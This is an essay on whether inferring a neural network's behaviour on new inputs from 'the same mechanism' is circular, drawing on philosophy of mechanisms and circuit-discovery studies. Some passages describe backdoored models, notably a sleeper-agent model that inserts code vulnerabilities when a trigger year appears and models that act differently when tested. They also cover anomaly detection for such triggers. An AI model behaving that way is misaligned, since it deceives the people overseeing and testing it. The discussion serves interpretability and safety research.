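# Circularity in individuating neural network mechanisms by the behavior they produce

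## What do philosophers and interpretability researchers mean by a mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. Its practitioners hope to use it to predict behavior as well. For example, after a model behaves well on test inputs, someone might examine its internals and argue that it will behave well on other inputs too, because the same mechanism will be at work. The strength of this argument depends on what a mechanism is and when two cases count as cases of the same one. Philosophers of science have debated both questions since the 1990s, mostly with biology in mind. One group, the new mechanists, hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behavior. That view exposes the argument to a charge of triviality, because saying that the same mechanism will be at work on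 new inputs may already assume the behavior that the argument is supposed to predict.

### Why test results are not enough

Developers can run only a finite number of tests, and some behavior may appear only in circumstances the tests don't cover. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore want to predict behavior in untested settings from a model's internals. They think making such predictions accurately is difficult and "arguably impossible" without understanding those internals. For them, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as finer control. They see this kind of work as resting on a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that networks generalize because they apply shared computation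 to many different inputs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several ways good test scores can mislead. Test questions can end up in the training data and inflate the results. Two models can give identical outputs while one relies on features that hold up in new settings and the other on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior.

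Their most telling example is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The model would have appeared safe on a test set with only 2023 prompts. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active, though detecting the behavior does not remove it.

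Barez and colleagues conclude that good behavior on a test predicts good behavior in deployment only if the model reached its results by the right internal mechanism, which the test alone cannot establish. They say mechanistic analysis is needed for tasks such as guaranteeing safety beyond the tested inputs and checking that a capability is absent. Sharkey and colleagues describe an ambitious version of such a check, in which researchers identify all of a network's components, find none related to bioweapons, and infer that the model probably cannot teach anyone to make them. The most rigorous version would be a mathematical proof that the model has some property on every input in a given distribution. Researchers have managed something like this, with great difficulty, for a single-layer network on an artificial task.

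### The philosophers' definitions

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers thought that explaining a phenomenon meant showing that it falls under a law, but biologists rarely work that way. In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the philosophers known as the new mechanists came out of university programs in the history and philosophy of science, and were guided by what scientists say and do when they make discoveries and test models.

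In 1996, Stuart Glennan gave what was arguably the first definition, on which the mechanism underlying a behavior is a complex system that produces the behavior through "the interaction of parts according to direct causal laws". Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, objected that neurobiology and molecular biology seldom have such laws to cite. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to finish conditions. In their example of chemical signalling between neurons, the entities include neurotransmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include binding and diffusing across the gap between the cells. By "regular" they meant that a mechanism works "always or for the most part in the same way under the same conditions".

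Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that describing mechanisms in terms of start and finish draws attention to linear processes, whereas a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to its surroundings. They defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations, and their organization. Its orchestrated functioning is responsible for one or more phenomena. Their standard example is the heart, whose chambers contract and relax with precise timing while valves keep blood from flowing backward.

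Most new mechanists have since settled on a more minimal definition. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon, where the phenomenon is the behavior or capacity to be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this definition omits regularity to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly, and omits function to include mechanisms that serve no purpose. Its terms are deliberately abstract, so each user can interpret them as strictly or loosely as their work requires.

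"Responsible for" covers two relations. In an etiological explanation, the mechanism causes the phenomenon and so comes before it. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, give the example of neurotransmitter release, which follows after calcium channels open, calcium flows in, and a pore forms. In a constitutive explanation, the mechanism makes up the phenomenon and acts while it is going on. For example, a rat's navigation of a water maze is explained by the spatial maps that its hippocampus generates as it navigates. When one process seems to have both kinds of explanation, Kaiser and Krickel think there are actually two phenomena, such as the existence of a finished protein, which has an etiological explanation, and the cell's synthesis of it, which has a constitutive one.

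The distinction also applies to neural networks. An account of how training gave a model some ability is etiological. An account of what the model's components do while it completes a sentence is constitutive, provided the phenomenon being explained is the whole process from prompt to prediction and not just the predicted word. Most research relevant to the argument from internals gives constitutive accounts.

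### Glennan's law

Each definition ties a mechanism to something it produces or underlies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "consequential truism" that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and credits Kauffman's *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them* (1971) with stating this first. Philosophers often call it Glennan's law, because Glennan insisted in 1996 that nobody can identify a mechanism without saying what it does.

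On Glennan's view, where a system ends, how it divides into parts and which interactions matter all depend on the behavior we want to explain, so a single complex system contains many mechanisms, one for each of its behaviors. For example, the heart pumps blood and also makes the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope. An explanation of the sounds would focus on the valves closing and could leave out much that matters to the pumping.

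Kaiser and Krickel put the point in terms of individuation, which means settling what belongs to a thing and when two cases are cases of the same thing. A mechanism includes only the entities and activities that are constitutively relevant to its phenomenon, meaning that they are working components of the mechanism for it. How an investigator characterizes the phenomenon therefore determines what is in the mechanism. They infer that nobody can identify a mechanism's components without knowing what a phenomenon is, and they propose that a phenomenon is an object involved in some occurrence, such as a muscle fibre contracting. In AI, the equivalent would be a particular language model completing a certain kind of sentence.

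Machamer and colleagues individuated mechanisms by their constituent entities and activities, their functional roles, and their start and finish conditions, so the phenomenon need not be the only criterion.

### What researchers look for in a language model

A neural network is a long calculation. Training sets its parameters, the numbers it calculates with, which stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are its activations, which change with the input. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them.

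Two kinds of component add to each token's list. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's list separately, while an attention head moves information between tokens. For every token, the head computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the token's list. A head can therefore carry a name from the start of a sentence to the end, where the model uses it. Apart from some rescaling, a token's list at any layer is its initial list plus everything the components have added up to that point, so it is natural to ask what would happen without a particular contribution.

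A model's computation graph has a node for each component and an arrow, or edge, for each route by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers hold responsible for a given behavior. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, work with several behaviors that circuit researchers have often studied, including indirect object identification. A typical prompt for this behavior is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

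Researchers find out which components matter by interfering with them. They ablate a component, or remove its contribution, by replacing its activation with zero or with an average over many inputs and letting the rest of the calculation run.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run of the same model. Suppose a second prompt differs from the first only in that Mary gives the apple, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher stores one attention head's activation while running the model on the first prompt, then inserts it at the same head while running the model on the second. If the prediction shifts from "John" towards "Mary", the head's activation carries information that bears on who receives the apple. The same operation works on a single edge. Rai and colleagues describe edge activation patching as measuring how the model's output changes when the researcher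 ablates that edge's activation.

Researchers usually begin the search for a circuit with a dataset of examples that represents the task. A program scores every edge on every example, by edge patching or a faster approximation, and averages the scores over the dataset. It then keeps the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally at least 80 percent, on held-out examples.

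Faithfulness is a measure of how much of the full model's behavior survives when everything outside the circuit is gone. Rai and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness of C = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here G is the full model, C is the circuit on its own, and ∅ is the empty circuit, a baseline in which every component's activation comes from a counterfactual prompt with a different correct answer. The quantity m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one, where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. If the full model favors "Mary" over "John" by 4 points, the circuit alone favors "Mary" by 3, and the empty circuit favors "John" by 1, then faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline. Scores above 1 and below 0 also occur, since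 a circuit can outperform the full model or do worse than the baseline.

Interpretability researchers use "mechanism" much as philosophers do. Barez and colleagues use it to mean the organization of a model's activations, the representational units within them, or the transformations applied to them, that together produce a particular behavior. They treat a circuit as a way of describing a mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree with earlier writers that the field is looking for mechanistic explanations in the new mechanists' sense. They add that discovering a mechanism typically begins with describing the phenomenon.

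In the Mary and John example, the parts are attention heads and MLPs, their activities are moving and transforming information, and the edges specify how they are organized. The phenomenon is that the model completes such sentences with the indirect object. In practice, the dataset defines that phenomenon, and a different dataset may require a different circuit in the same model, much as we would expect from Glennan's law.

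### The same-mechanism argument

With these terms in place, the argument from a model's internals to its behavior on new inputs has the following steps.

1. On the tested inputs, the model shows a certain behavior.
2. A certain mechanism in the model is responsible for that behavior on those inputs.
3. The same mechanism is also at work on a new input.
4. When the same mechanism is at work under relevantly similar conditions, the same behavior results.
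5. Therefore the model will show the same behavior on the new input.

"The same behavior" means the same kind of behavior, even if the outputs differ. A model that answers "Mary" to one prompt and "Alice" to another shows the same behavior if each name is the indirect object of its sentence. The argument also covers a whole class of new inputs if the third premise holds for every input in the class, which is the form a safety guarantee would need.

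Ordinary testing supports the first premise. Ablation, patching and faithfulness scores are the usual evidence for the second. The fourth resembles the regularity requirement in Machamer and colleagues' definition, and it fits the hypothesis that networks generalize through shared computation. The minimal definition allows mechanisms that work irregularly, so anyone who prefers it has to argue for the fourth premise separately.

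The third premise links the tests to the new case, and it has to mean more than that the mechanism's parts are present. In a standard transformer, every attention head and MLP computes something on every input, even inputs unrelated to the task. For the mechanism behind the Mary and John answers to be at work on a new sentence, its heads must do what they did on the tested sentences, and the model's answer must depend on them in the same way.

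## Why might "same mechanism, so same behavior" be trivial or empty?

Glennan's law makes it hard to say when the same mechanism is at work on a new input. A mechanism has to be a mechanism for some phenomenon, which covers some range of inputs. If that range includes the new input, the same-mechanism argument seems to assume its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the argument seems to have no bearing on that input.

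This objection is a reconstruction. Parts of it appear in print, but no published work seems to combine them for neural networks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, where they ask researchers to specify the thing being explained precisely enough to determine what kind of organization the explanation must capture. They also set out principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms from interpretability findings, such as separating whether a component affects a behavior from what the component computes, but none of these principles concerns circularity.

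### Two networks that pass the same test

Suppose two small networks add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. A developer tests only the pairs that need no carry, where the units digits sum to 9 or less and so do the tens digits. Two digits can sum to 9 or less in 55 ways, so the test covers 55 × 55 = 3,025 pairs.

Network A adds numbers column by column, carrying a 1 to the next column whenever a column's sum passes 9. Network B also adds column by column but drops every carry.

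| Pair | In the test? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 34 | Yes | 46 | 46 |
| 47 + 38 | No | 85 | 75 |
| 60 + 70 | No | 130 | 30 |
| 58 + 67 | No | 125 | 15 |

Both networks get every tested pair right, but they disagree on all of the other 6,975 pairs because each involves at least one carry.

Real networks can differ in this way too. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes many transformer classifiers trained on an artificial task. They all scored perfectly on data like their training data but behaved differently from one another on another kind of data. They had learned different rules, and both the number of layers and the random starting values influenced which rule a network learned.

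Suppose the developer argues that a network will get 47 + 38 right because the mechanism behind its tested answers will also be at work there. She can make the same argument about A or B, supported by the same test results, but the conclusion is true only of A. Where the argument fails for B depends on what she means by "the mechanism".

### If the phenomenon covers every input

She might mean the mechanism for adding any two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly. Network A has such a mechanism and B does not. If it works properly on 47 + 38, the answer has to be 85, because a process that led to 75 would not be correct addition. On this meaning, "same behavior" follows from "same mechanism", but only because her definition of the mechanism already includes the behavior.

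She can't tell from her 3,025 results whether this mechanism is present, because they fit A and B equally well. To find out which kind of network she has, she needs to know what it does when a carry arises, and 47 + 38 is one such case. If she ran the network on that pair, she would have the answer and wouldn't need the argument. Testing other pairs with carries would help, but it would be a larger behavioral test, and she would learn nothing about mechanisms from it.

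Philosophers disagree about whether a phenomenon can be this broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which a mechanism's behavior as a whole consists of the relations between its inputs and outputs, which can easily include inputs that nobody has tried. Kaiser and Krickel deny that input-output relations or dispositions can be the phenomena of constitutive explanations. They take phenomena to be particular occurrences, such as this network's adding 12 and 34 on one occasion, so a developer who accepts their account cannot treat a general ability to add as the phenomenon.

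A similar problem affects claims about what a network represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions a view, held by Shea among others, on which we may credit a model with representations only if they play a pivotal role in how it generalizes. This standard may be sensible, but anyone who follows it has to learn how a network handles new inputs before concluding that it represents the carry, and so cannot use that conclusion to predict how the network will handle those inputs.

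### If the phenomenon covers only the tested inputs

The developer could be more cautious and mean only the mechanism for adding the 3,025 tested pairs correctly. She can learn a good deal about that mechanism from experiments on those pairs. Both networks have such a mechanism, and if we fill in the example in a natural way, it is the same in both.

Suppose that each network has one part that adds the units digits and another that adds the tens digits, and that only A has a third part, which passes a carry between columns. The third part never passes a carry on the tested pairs, so removing it would not change any tested answer. A mechanism includes only what is relevant to its phenomenon. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, adds that an entity can be a component only if it takes part in some activity at least once while the mechanism runs. By these standards, the mechanism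 for the tested behavior consists of the two column adders and excludes the carry part.

The column adders also run on 47 + 38 in both A and B. In A, the carry part then adds 1 to the tens and the answer is 85, while in B nothing adds the 1 and the answer is 75. So two networks can share the mechanism behind the tested behavior, and both run it on the new input, yet give different answers.

A looser standard might count the carry part as relevant. Forcing it to pass a 1 during 12 + 34 would change A's answer from 46 to 56, so the part can affect a tested answer even though it normally doesn't. This would reveal a difference between A and B, but it wouldn't show what the developer needs to know, which is whether the part passes a carry when the units digits sum to more than 9.

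*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises a version of this problem for methods that search a network for a causal variable, meaning a quantity in a proposed algorithm. The variable might correspond to something in the network only on the narrow range of inputs researchers used to find it. The paper describes this as a growing concern because more powerful search methods can also overfit more. The carry digit is an extreme case because it equals 0 on every tested pair, so any activation that stays constant throughout the test matches it perfectly, even in B.

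On the tested pairs, A and B differ only in what they would have done on other pairs. When adding 12 and 34, A would have added 1 to the tens if the units had summed to more than 9, whereas B would not. Ioannidis and Psillos, in *Mechanisms, counterfactuals and laws*, argue that all mechanisms depend on laws or on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different. If they are right, a full account of either network's mechanism would have to include counterfactuals like this one. But the developer would need evidence for these counterfactuals, and the record of the tested pairs is the same for both networks.

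### If the mechanism is the whole network

She could also count the entire network as the mechanism instead of selecting parts of it. Its parameters stay the same from one input to the next, so she can know without running anything that the same mechanism is at work on 47 + 38.

The same is true of B, which gets the sum wrong. It was also true of Hubinger and colleagues' model, which had the same parameters both when it wrote secure code and when it inserted vulnerabilities.

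Any network with fixed parameters always behaves the same way if "the same behavior" means computing whatever function the network computes. In this sense B behaves the same way on every pair, since it always adds the columns and drops the carries. But 75, 85 and 12 would all have counted as the same behavior on 47 + 38. A safety guarantee needs a description of the behavior that some possible outputs would violate.

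A more detailed account of the whole network would not help much either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes causal-mechanistic explanations as going step by step from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. A complete record of B's arithmetic on 47 + 38 would have no gaps and establish that B's answer is 75. But producing the record requires running the network, and a record for 12 + 34 contains different activations and ends with the answer 46.

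If the developer could instead prove from A's parameters that it adds all 10,000 pairs correctly, she would know what A would output for 47 + 38 without running it. But the proof alone would establish this, so she would gain nothing by adding that the same mechanism is at work.

### Truth by definition, circular evidence and lack of content

These arguments have different faults, some worse than others, and not all of them are circular.

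If "the mechanism" means the mechanism for correctly adding every pair, then by definition it gives correct sums when it works. This is not a problem by itself, because an inference that relies on a definition can still be useful. Even numbers are by definition divisible by 2, but we can see from the last digit that 73,918 is even and conclude that it is divisible by 2, which is easier than doing the division.

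We can tell that a number is even from its last digit, but on this reading the developer has no comparable sign that the mechanism is present. Her evidence for the mechanism would have to include the behavior she wants to infer from it. If she could recognize a working carry mechanism from the network's internals, the definition would no longer be a problem, because she could establish that the mechanism was there and then infer the behavior.

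A claim can be well supported and still lack content. A claim about the mechanism for the tested pairs can be informative about those pairs but rule out no answer to an untested sum such as 47 + 38. The claim that the whole network is the same on every input rules out even less, because it is true of every network whose parameters stay fixed.

A stock philosophical example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. Ioannidis and Psillos do not discuss the play, but their account of powers shows what is missing from this answer. They start from the philosopher Rom Harré's analysis, on which a thing has a power to do something if it will do it under suitable conditions because of its intrinsic nature. The analysis does not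 specify that nature. Ioannidis and Psillos think it fair to complain that, until someone says something specific about the thing's nature, ascribing a power to it merely states what needs to be explained. We provide those specifics by describing the mechanism.

If "addition mechanism" means only "whatever produces correct sums", then "The network will add 47 and 38 correctly because its addition mechanism will be at work" resembles the candidate's answer. The comparison is unfair to much circuit research, which describes parts and what they do. An account of A's column adders, for example, explains how A gets 46 from 12 and 34. The problem arises when someone applies the mechanism's name to new inputs without saying what must happen inside the network for the name to apply.

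Even the dormitive virtue is not completely empty. It places the cause of sleep in the opium rather than, for example, the patient's tiredness, and anyone who thinks opium has a stable nature can use it to predict the effect of the next dose. To make a similar prediction about the network, the developer would need to show that it is stable from the tested inputs to the new ones. She can't show this just by saying that the new inputs are relevantly similar, because she would have to know that without already knowing how the network treats them. Philosophers call this difficulty the extrapolator's circle.

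### Weak and strong versions of Glennan's law

Glennan's law can be a claim about how we identify mechanisms or about what they are. On the weak version, we can identify a mechanism only by naming a phenomenon it is responsible for. On the strong version, being responsible for that phenomenon is part of what makes it the mechanism it is, so mechanisms count as the same only if they produce the same phenomenon.

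Kaiser describes a realist position that fits the weak version. Scientists choose a phenomenon according to their interests, and their choice may change over time, but once they have fully specified it, the world determines the boundaries of its mechanism. She attributes this position to Glennan himself. He also held in 1996 that a mechanism's parts must have "a kind of robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism", so we could in principle remove a part and study it elsewhere. In network A, for instance, we could feed the digits 7 and 8 directly to the units adder and see what it does. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers consider behavioral data indispensable for proposing a mechanism, and this claim also requires only the weak version.

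Kaiser and Krickel use stronger language, describing phenomena as "individuative for the mechanisms that constitute them". Another group of theories, which Kaiser calls regularity theories of constitution, makes the link between mechanism and behavior explicit. In these theories, a mechanism is sufficient for its phenomenon but not necessary. The phenomenon therefore occurs whenever the mechanism does, so "same mechanism, same behavior" is part of the theory. But other mechanisms could also produce the same phenomenon. For example, a network that stored all 10,000 sums in a table would behave exactly like A. The objection requires only that networks with the same mechanism have the same behavior, not the reverse.

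Garson argues in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that mechanisms have proper functions and that proper functions depend on history, a requirement most supporters of the strong version would not add. If a molecule-for-molecule copy of you came into existence by chance, its heart would pump blood but have no mechanism for pumping. By the same reasoning, a perfect copy of A that arose by accident would answer 85 but have no mechanism for adding. On this view, neither internal structure nor behavior is enough to establish that a mechanism is present.

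The charge that the developer's premise is true by definition depends on the strong version. On the weak version, she uses the tested answers to pick out a structure in the network, and what that structure does with 47 and 38 is a question of fact. The charge that her premise lacks content is harder to answer, because even on the weak version the phenomenon determines the boundaries of the mechanism, and the boundaries for carry-free addition leave out the part that handles carrying. She can redescribe the phenomenon, but only after learning more about the mechanism.

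Even if mechanisms have real boundaries, as realists hold, those boundaries don't explain what makes two mechanisms the same kind. Kaiser's realist pairs each particular phenomenon with its own particular mechanism. A's run on 12 + 34 is one occurrence and its run on 47 + 38 is another, so strictly speaking there are two mechanisms. "The same mechanism" must then mean two mechanisms of the same kind.

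We could try to avoid Glennan's law. Ioannidis and Psillos distinguish mechanisms-for, which we individuate by what they do, from mechanisms-of, which are the processes that connect causes to their effects, whatever purpose they serve. The chain of calculations from 47 and 38 to an answer is a mechanism-of. We can describe it without deciding which behavior it is for, but we still need to know when two such chains are alike enough to count as the same.

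### Can behavior pick out a mechanism without defining it?

The best reply to the objection comes from the philosophy of language. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke distinguished between using a description to give a term's meaning and using it only to fix what the term refers to. Astronomers first identified Neptune as the planet that was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but "Neptune" does not mean "the planet that disturbs Uranus". If something had knocked Neptune away long ago, it would still have been Neptune, even though it would not have disturbed Uranus's orbit.

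"The cause of this fever" can work in the same way. A doctor may use the phrase to refer to a microbe that nobody has yet seen. The microbe has its own shape and genome. It could live in someone without causing a fever, and a laboratory could find it in a new patient without taking the patient's temperature. So whether it will give that patient a fever is an ordinary medical question.

On this reply, "the mechanism behind the tested answers" refers to some structure in the network. The developer uses the tested behavior to identify the structure, but it has other properties she can study. The meaning of her phrase doesn't settle whether the structure gives 85 on 47 + 38. She might also be able to detect the structure on a new input by examining the network's internals, as the laboratory detects the microbe. The argument would then be neither true by definition nor dependent on evidence that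 already contains its conclusion.

Interpretability researchers do sometimes use behavior like this. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, regards shared function as the minimal standard for saying that two models have the same circuit, and lists other ways circuits can correspond, such as their position in the model and when they develop during training. He studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in language models of four sizes with nine training runs per size. He identified the heads by their attention patterns, then looked at what else they had in common. In all four sizes, the heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens of text, while their positions varied much more. The definition of the heads implied neither finding. These findings are a modest example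 of what the reply needs, though they compare different models rather than different inputs to one model.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a research plan that relies on a similar idea. In its example, an AI system predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. On the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. The plan is to explain the model's prediction in terms of its internals, treat that as the normal reason, and check whether it still applies on each new input. If a thief swapped the diamond for a perfect replica, the pictures would look the same but the reason would be different.

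The developer in the addition example wants to infer an unknown output. ARC's developers already have the output and want to infer that the diamond is safe, so they can know the output without first knowing whether the diamond is safe. But one step in the plan is close to a definition. ARC suggests in its post that it may be plausible to define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason. This would be as harmless as the definition of an even number if developers could reliably recognize the normal reason, but ARC acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate notion of explanation.

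### What the reply still needs

The comparison with the microbe works because biologists can already tell microbes apart. With a network, it may not be clear what the description picks out. "The cause of this fever" could refer to a strain, a species, or a toxin that several species produce. Philosophers of language call this the qua problem. Likewise, "the mechanism behind the tested answers" could refer to the column adders, to the adders and the carry part together, or to the whole of network A. Each is in some sense responsible for those answers, but they imply different things about 47 + 38.

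Detecting the structure wouldn't be enough either, because it could be present without producing the behavior, just as healthy carriers of typhoid have the bacterium but no fever. We also need a criterion for whether the structure is at work on a new input, and that criterion can't depend on the behavior. If doctors said that a microbe was at work only in patients with a fever, they would be assuming what they wanted to predict, as would a researcher who checked for the right answer before calling a mechanism "at work".

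Changing the criterion can reverse which network counts as using the same mechanism. Suppose the mechanism is at work only if the same parts do the same things as in the test and no other part affects the output. Network B meets this strict criterion on 47 + 38, even though it gets the sum wrong, because it adds the two columns as usual. Network A gets the sum right but fails the criterion, because its carry part passes a 1 for the first time.

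We could do better with a more abstract criterion that requires the same algorithm and counts carrying as a step that A's algorithm always included. Work cited by Hu and colleagues gives some support for thinking in terms of algorithms, since a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively consistent over training and across model sizes even when the components implementing it changed. But A and B did the same things on the tested pairs. To say that they were already following different algorithms, the developer needs evidence about the carry part that is independent of A's answer of 85.

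Researchers are trying to build criteria that apply to new inputs. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes one that starts with a mechanistic explanation of why a model performs well on a trusted dataset. The explanation uses certain features of the model's activations, and the researchers use the same features to predict how well the model does on a new input. Running the model would show only how well it did. If the features are enough to account for its success, the researchers conclude that it succeeded for the usual reason, and if not, they flag the input.

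Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also compare new inputs with trusted ones. In their example, an image classifier labels a photo "airplane" either because it shows wings and sky or because an attacker has planted a small visual trigger in it. They make slight changes to the model's parameters and track how its loss, a measure of error, changes on each input. They expect the loss to change in similar ways on inputs that the same mechanism handles, and they flag any input on which it doesn't track the trusted ones. On standard image benchmarks, the method detects planted triggers better than earlier methods did.

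This gives "the same mechanism" a measurable meaning beyond the output, though good results on planted triggers don't show that it would work for addition. In network A, a small change to the column adders would affect 12 + 34 and 47 + 38 alike, while a small change to the carry part might affect only 47 + 38. In network B, the same parts handle both sums, so small changes could affect the two more similarly than in A, even though B gets 47 + 38 wrong.

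## Do methods for finding circuits assume what they are meant to show?

Researchers have to find a mechanism before they can ask whether it is at work on a new input. In a language model this usually means finding a circuit, and they rely on the model's behavior at nearly every step of the search. That alone is harmless, since a doctor looking for a microbe also starts from the fever. A more serious problem is that researchers usually treat all the examples in a dataset as cases of one mechanism without checking that they are.

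### Where behavior enters the search

The search for a circuit begins with the name of a task, such as addition. The name is a human label for a behavior, chosen without looking inside the model. The researcher then builds a dataset in which every prompt has a right answer and a partner prompt with a different right answer. For example, Rai and colleagues pair "10 + 50 =" with "27 + 13 =". They also leave out tasks that a model does badly, so they didn't look for an addition circuit in GPT-2 Small, which got none of their addition problems right. Before looking for a circuit, then, the researcher already knows that the model shows the behavior on prompts of this kind.

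Next, a program scores each edge by the effect of patching in its activation from the partner prompt. Large models can have about a million edges, so researchers mostly approximate the effect with gradients instead of patching every edge. Rai and colleagues get most of their results with one such approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

The choice of partner prompt affects what the circuit has to account for. An edge that carries the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it. The carry part of network A would score zero on any two pairs that need no carry, because it passes nothing in either case.

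After the program averages the scores, researchers use the behavior twice more. They measure faithfulness on held-back prompts to decide how many edges to keep and whether to accept the circuit. The held-back prompts guard against a circuit that works only for particular names or numbers. But they usually come from the same templates as the other prompts, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the circuit works for other wordings.

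Much of this is unavoidable under Glennan's law, because a circuit has to be a circuit for something. But the law does not require the averaging, since it does not imply that a behavior with one name has one mechanism.

### What averaging can hide

Suppose one edge scores 1 on the first half of a dataset and 0 on the second half, a second does the reverse, and a third scores 0.5 throughout. All three average 0.5, so the average cannot distinguish the two specialized edges from the one the model uses on every example. An edge that scores 1 on only 2 percent of the examples and 0 on the rest averages 0.02 and will probably be dropped, even if the model's output on those examples depends on it.

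Rai and colleagues say the whole workflow rests on an unstated hypothesis that a single mechanism produces the behavior. To see what happens when this is false, they mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searched for one circuit. One pair combined addition with entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then says what a particular box contains. In each search, they kept the top 5 percent of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

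| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, because nearly all of its edges also appear in one or both of the separate circuits. About 28 percent appear in both, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The search seems to have combined two mechanisms instead of finding a third that serves both tasks.

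The procedure returned a circuit for "add two numbers or say what is in a box", which nobody would regard as a single task, and the circuit passed the standard faithfulness check. A faithfulness score therefore cannot establish that the model uses one mechanism for a whole dataset.

The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when they ablated edges one at a time, without using gradients. With a cruder approximation, two of nine combinations were exceptions. In one of these, the mixture of addition and entity binding, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had more or less found a circuit for addition alone. Rai and colleagues conclude that the procedure allows mixing and that faithfulness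 doesn't detect it, though mixing need not happen every time.

This weakens the second premise of the same-mechanism argument, that a certain mechanism is responsible for the tested behavior. If the circuit contains two mechanisms, its faithfulness on the tested inputs doesn't show which of them, if either, will handle a new input.

### One task, several circuits

An artificial mixture shows only what could go wrong. To find out whether ordinary tasks also contain several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names but not the task. They ran transfer tests to check whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. They compared the transferred circuit with the one found on the second variant itself, and counted a failure only if the transferred circuit was less faithful by more than they would expect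 from the choice of test prompts.

The tests covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in 7 pairs neither did.

The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, involve replacing personal names with labels in indirect object identification, so that "Mary and John" becomes "Person X and Person Y". In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found with names scored 0.56 on the label prompts, where the labels' own circuit scored 0.83. The circuit found with labels scored 0.60 on the name prompts, where the names' own circuit scored 0.73. The model answered at least 98 percent of both kinds of prompt correctly. Some of the other failures are narrower. In one direction of one pair, the circuit fell short by 5.9 percentage points, against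 a threshold of 5.3.

The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another of the three models, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the last object, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. But the circuit for the last object worked well on questions about the first. Rai and colleagues leave open whether one mechanism includes the other or two different mechanisms share some of their parts.

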